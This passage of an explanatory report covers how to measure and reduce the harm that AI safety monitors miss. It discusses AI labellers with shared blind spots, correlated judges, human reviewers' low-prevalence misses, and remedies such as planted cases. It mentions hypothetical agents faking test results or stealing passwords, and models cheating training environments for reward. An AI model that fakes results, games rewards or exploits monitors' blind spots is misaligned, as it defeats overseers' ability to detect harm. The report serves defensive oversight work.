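If the estimate used only people's labels for the 10,000 outputs, its variance would be about the true rate divided by 10,000. The AI labels can therefore improve the estimate only if the model and people disagree less often than harm occurs. Here they disagree on 0.109% of outputs, and 0.091% are harmful. The standard error is about 330 misses with the AI labels and 300 without them, so the company would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the model. A newer version of the method reduces this problem by giving weak AI labels less weight.

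It is better for people to check every output the model marked. If they check all 636 of these and a random 10,000 that the model passed, the standard error falls to about 100, with only 6% more reviews than reading 10,000 outputs without AI help. But the AI labels don't lower the limit on misses when the sample is clean. If people find no harm in the 10,000 outputs that the model passed, there could still be nearly 300 misses that the model overlooked, the same limit as after 10,000 clean reviews without a model.

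Prediction-powered inference also gives a wrong estimate if the rate of harm in the human-labelled sample differs from the rate in the traffic. Suppose half of the human-labelled cases in World B are planted harmful ones. The model overlooks 10% of those, so the company would conclude that the model undercounts harm by about 5% of all outputs, and would estimate about 51,000 misses instead of 900. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error because it uses r and f separately, and neither depends on how common harm is. The company could also correct the error by weighting the human-labelled cases to match the traffic.

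High agreement between AI and human labels does not make these corrections unnecessary. In World B, a labeller that marked nothing as harmful would agree with people on more than 99.9% of unflagged outputs. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that, for many measures of agreement, uncorrected AI scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software does not apply a correction with fewer than 15 human labels. The minimum would have to be far higher for a monitor, because 15 random unflagged outputs would almost certainly contain no harm.

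### When the labeller shares the monitor's blind spots

Suppose the AI labeller in World C accepts faked test results as real, as stage one does. It would mark some of the stolen passwords that stage one missed, along with some harmless outputs that an expert would then clear. The company would again estimate stage-one recall at about 50% instead of 5%.

People could find the error by labelling a random sample of the outputs that the AI passed. A sample of 10,000 would contain about nine faked results, but a sample of 1,000 would have about a 40% chance of containing none. People would also need to be able to recognise a faked result, which may require rerunning the test instead of just reading the transcript.

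Adding more AI labellers helps less than their number suggests. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent.

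Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, do not remove the shared errors either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

The choice of labeller matters most when the labeller is related to the model it judges. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given too. A company that uses its own model to label its own agents' transcripts should therefore check those labels against human labels and not rely on the labeller's record with other models.

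The company also cannot discover a labeller's bias by studying only the labeller's own verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers and may prefer elaborate ones. The comparisons alone cannot show whether a judge prefers an answer for its quality or for its elaborate wording, and collecting 26 times as many made no difference. Trusted labels can help, and so can showing the judge the same content in plain and elaborate wording. An AI company could give its labeller the same transcript with and without the agent's reassuring explanations. A change in the verdict would show that the explanations affect it, though a consistent verdict could still be wrong.

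### Reviewers who rarely see harm

People also become worse at finding something when they rarely see it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags or tumours in medical images. Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. People remain about as able to distinguish targets from other things, but they demand more evidence before they report one. The effect was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

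The effect also occurs in clinics. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when six of them later reviewed all 100 cases in one session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate as high as 30%.

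These results may not apply fully to AI transcripts, because people read transcripts rather than scan them for a shape. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, 2% to 5% of cases contained targets, while fewer than 0.1% of unflagged outputs are harmful even in World B. The effect was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such feedback, and without it people in some classification tasks start to count more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers could therefore miss more harmful outputs, mislabel more harmless ones as harmful, or both, so a company should test its own reviewers.

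### Reviewers who dismiss correct flags

Reviewers can also dismiss harm that a monitor has correctly flagged. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Some environments are flawed because a model can earn a reward by cheating. In August 2026, the company said that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on such environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It did not say how often this happened. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

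A wrong dismissal of this kind loses a true positive and makes the monitor look less precise. If engineers then adjust the monitor to avoid similar flags, it will miss more harm. The same mistake distorts prediction-powered inference, because the company counts a correct AI label as an error and subtracts it. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of the harm in World B's human-labelled sample, the estimate falls from 900 misses to 600.

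### Comparing the remedies

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes each reviewer catches half of the harmful outputs and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, and that their errors are independent. The expert confirms 95% of correct harmful labels and overturns 95% of incorrect ones. The 3,300 unflagged outputs from World B contain three harmful ones on average.

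| Procedure | True finds | False finds | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 0.75 | 0.003 | 6,600 |
| Majority of three reviewers | 1.5 | 0.01 | 9,900 |
| Either of two reviewers | 2.25 | 6.6 | 6,600 |
| Either of two reviewers, then an expert | 2.1 | 0.3 | 6,609 |

The last procedure is the best of these for measuring misses. A majority vote removes false finds but doesn't recover harm that most reviewers overlook. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this in data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes missed more. At Pinterest, by contrast, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about three percentage points more of the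 violations than a single reviewer did, and made fewer false finds. Voting improves recall when most reviewers would recognise the harm, and they are least likely to recognise it in the subtle cases that a monitor misses.

Real reviewers' errors are not independent, so a second reviewer will usually help less than the table suggests. Experiments have had mixed results on whether searching in pairs reduces the prevalence effect.

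Mixing planted cases into reviewers' normal work can improve their recall as well as measure it. Airports do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. When people searched for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one kind, detection of the other did not improve. If a company planted only stolen passwords, its reviewers might get better at finding passwords but not faked test results.

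*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But planting cases adds much less work than a second reader, who doubles it.

Epping and colleagues tested another inexpensive change on a medical labelling platform. Of the images people had to label, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers also mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. An AI company could ask its reviewers for probabilities and send an expert any output that a reviewer considers more than slightly likely to be harmful.

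Experts should also read a random share of the outputs that both reviewers passed. Otherwise the company has no direct evidence of how much harm its reviewers overlook.
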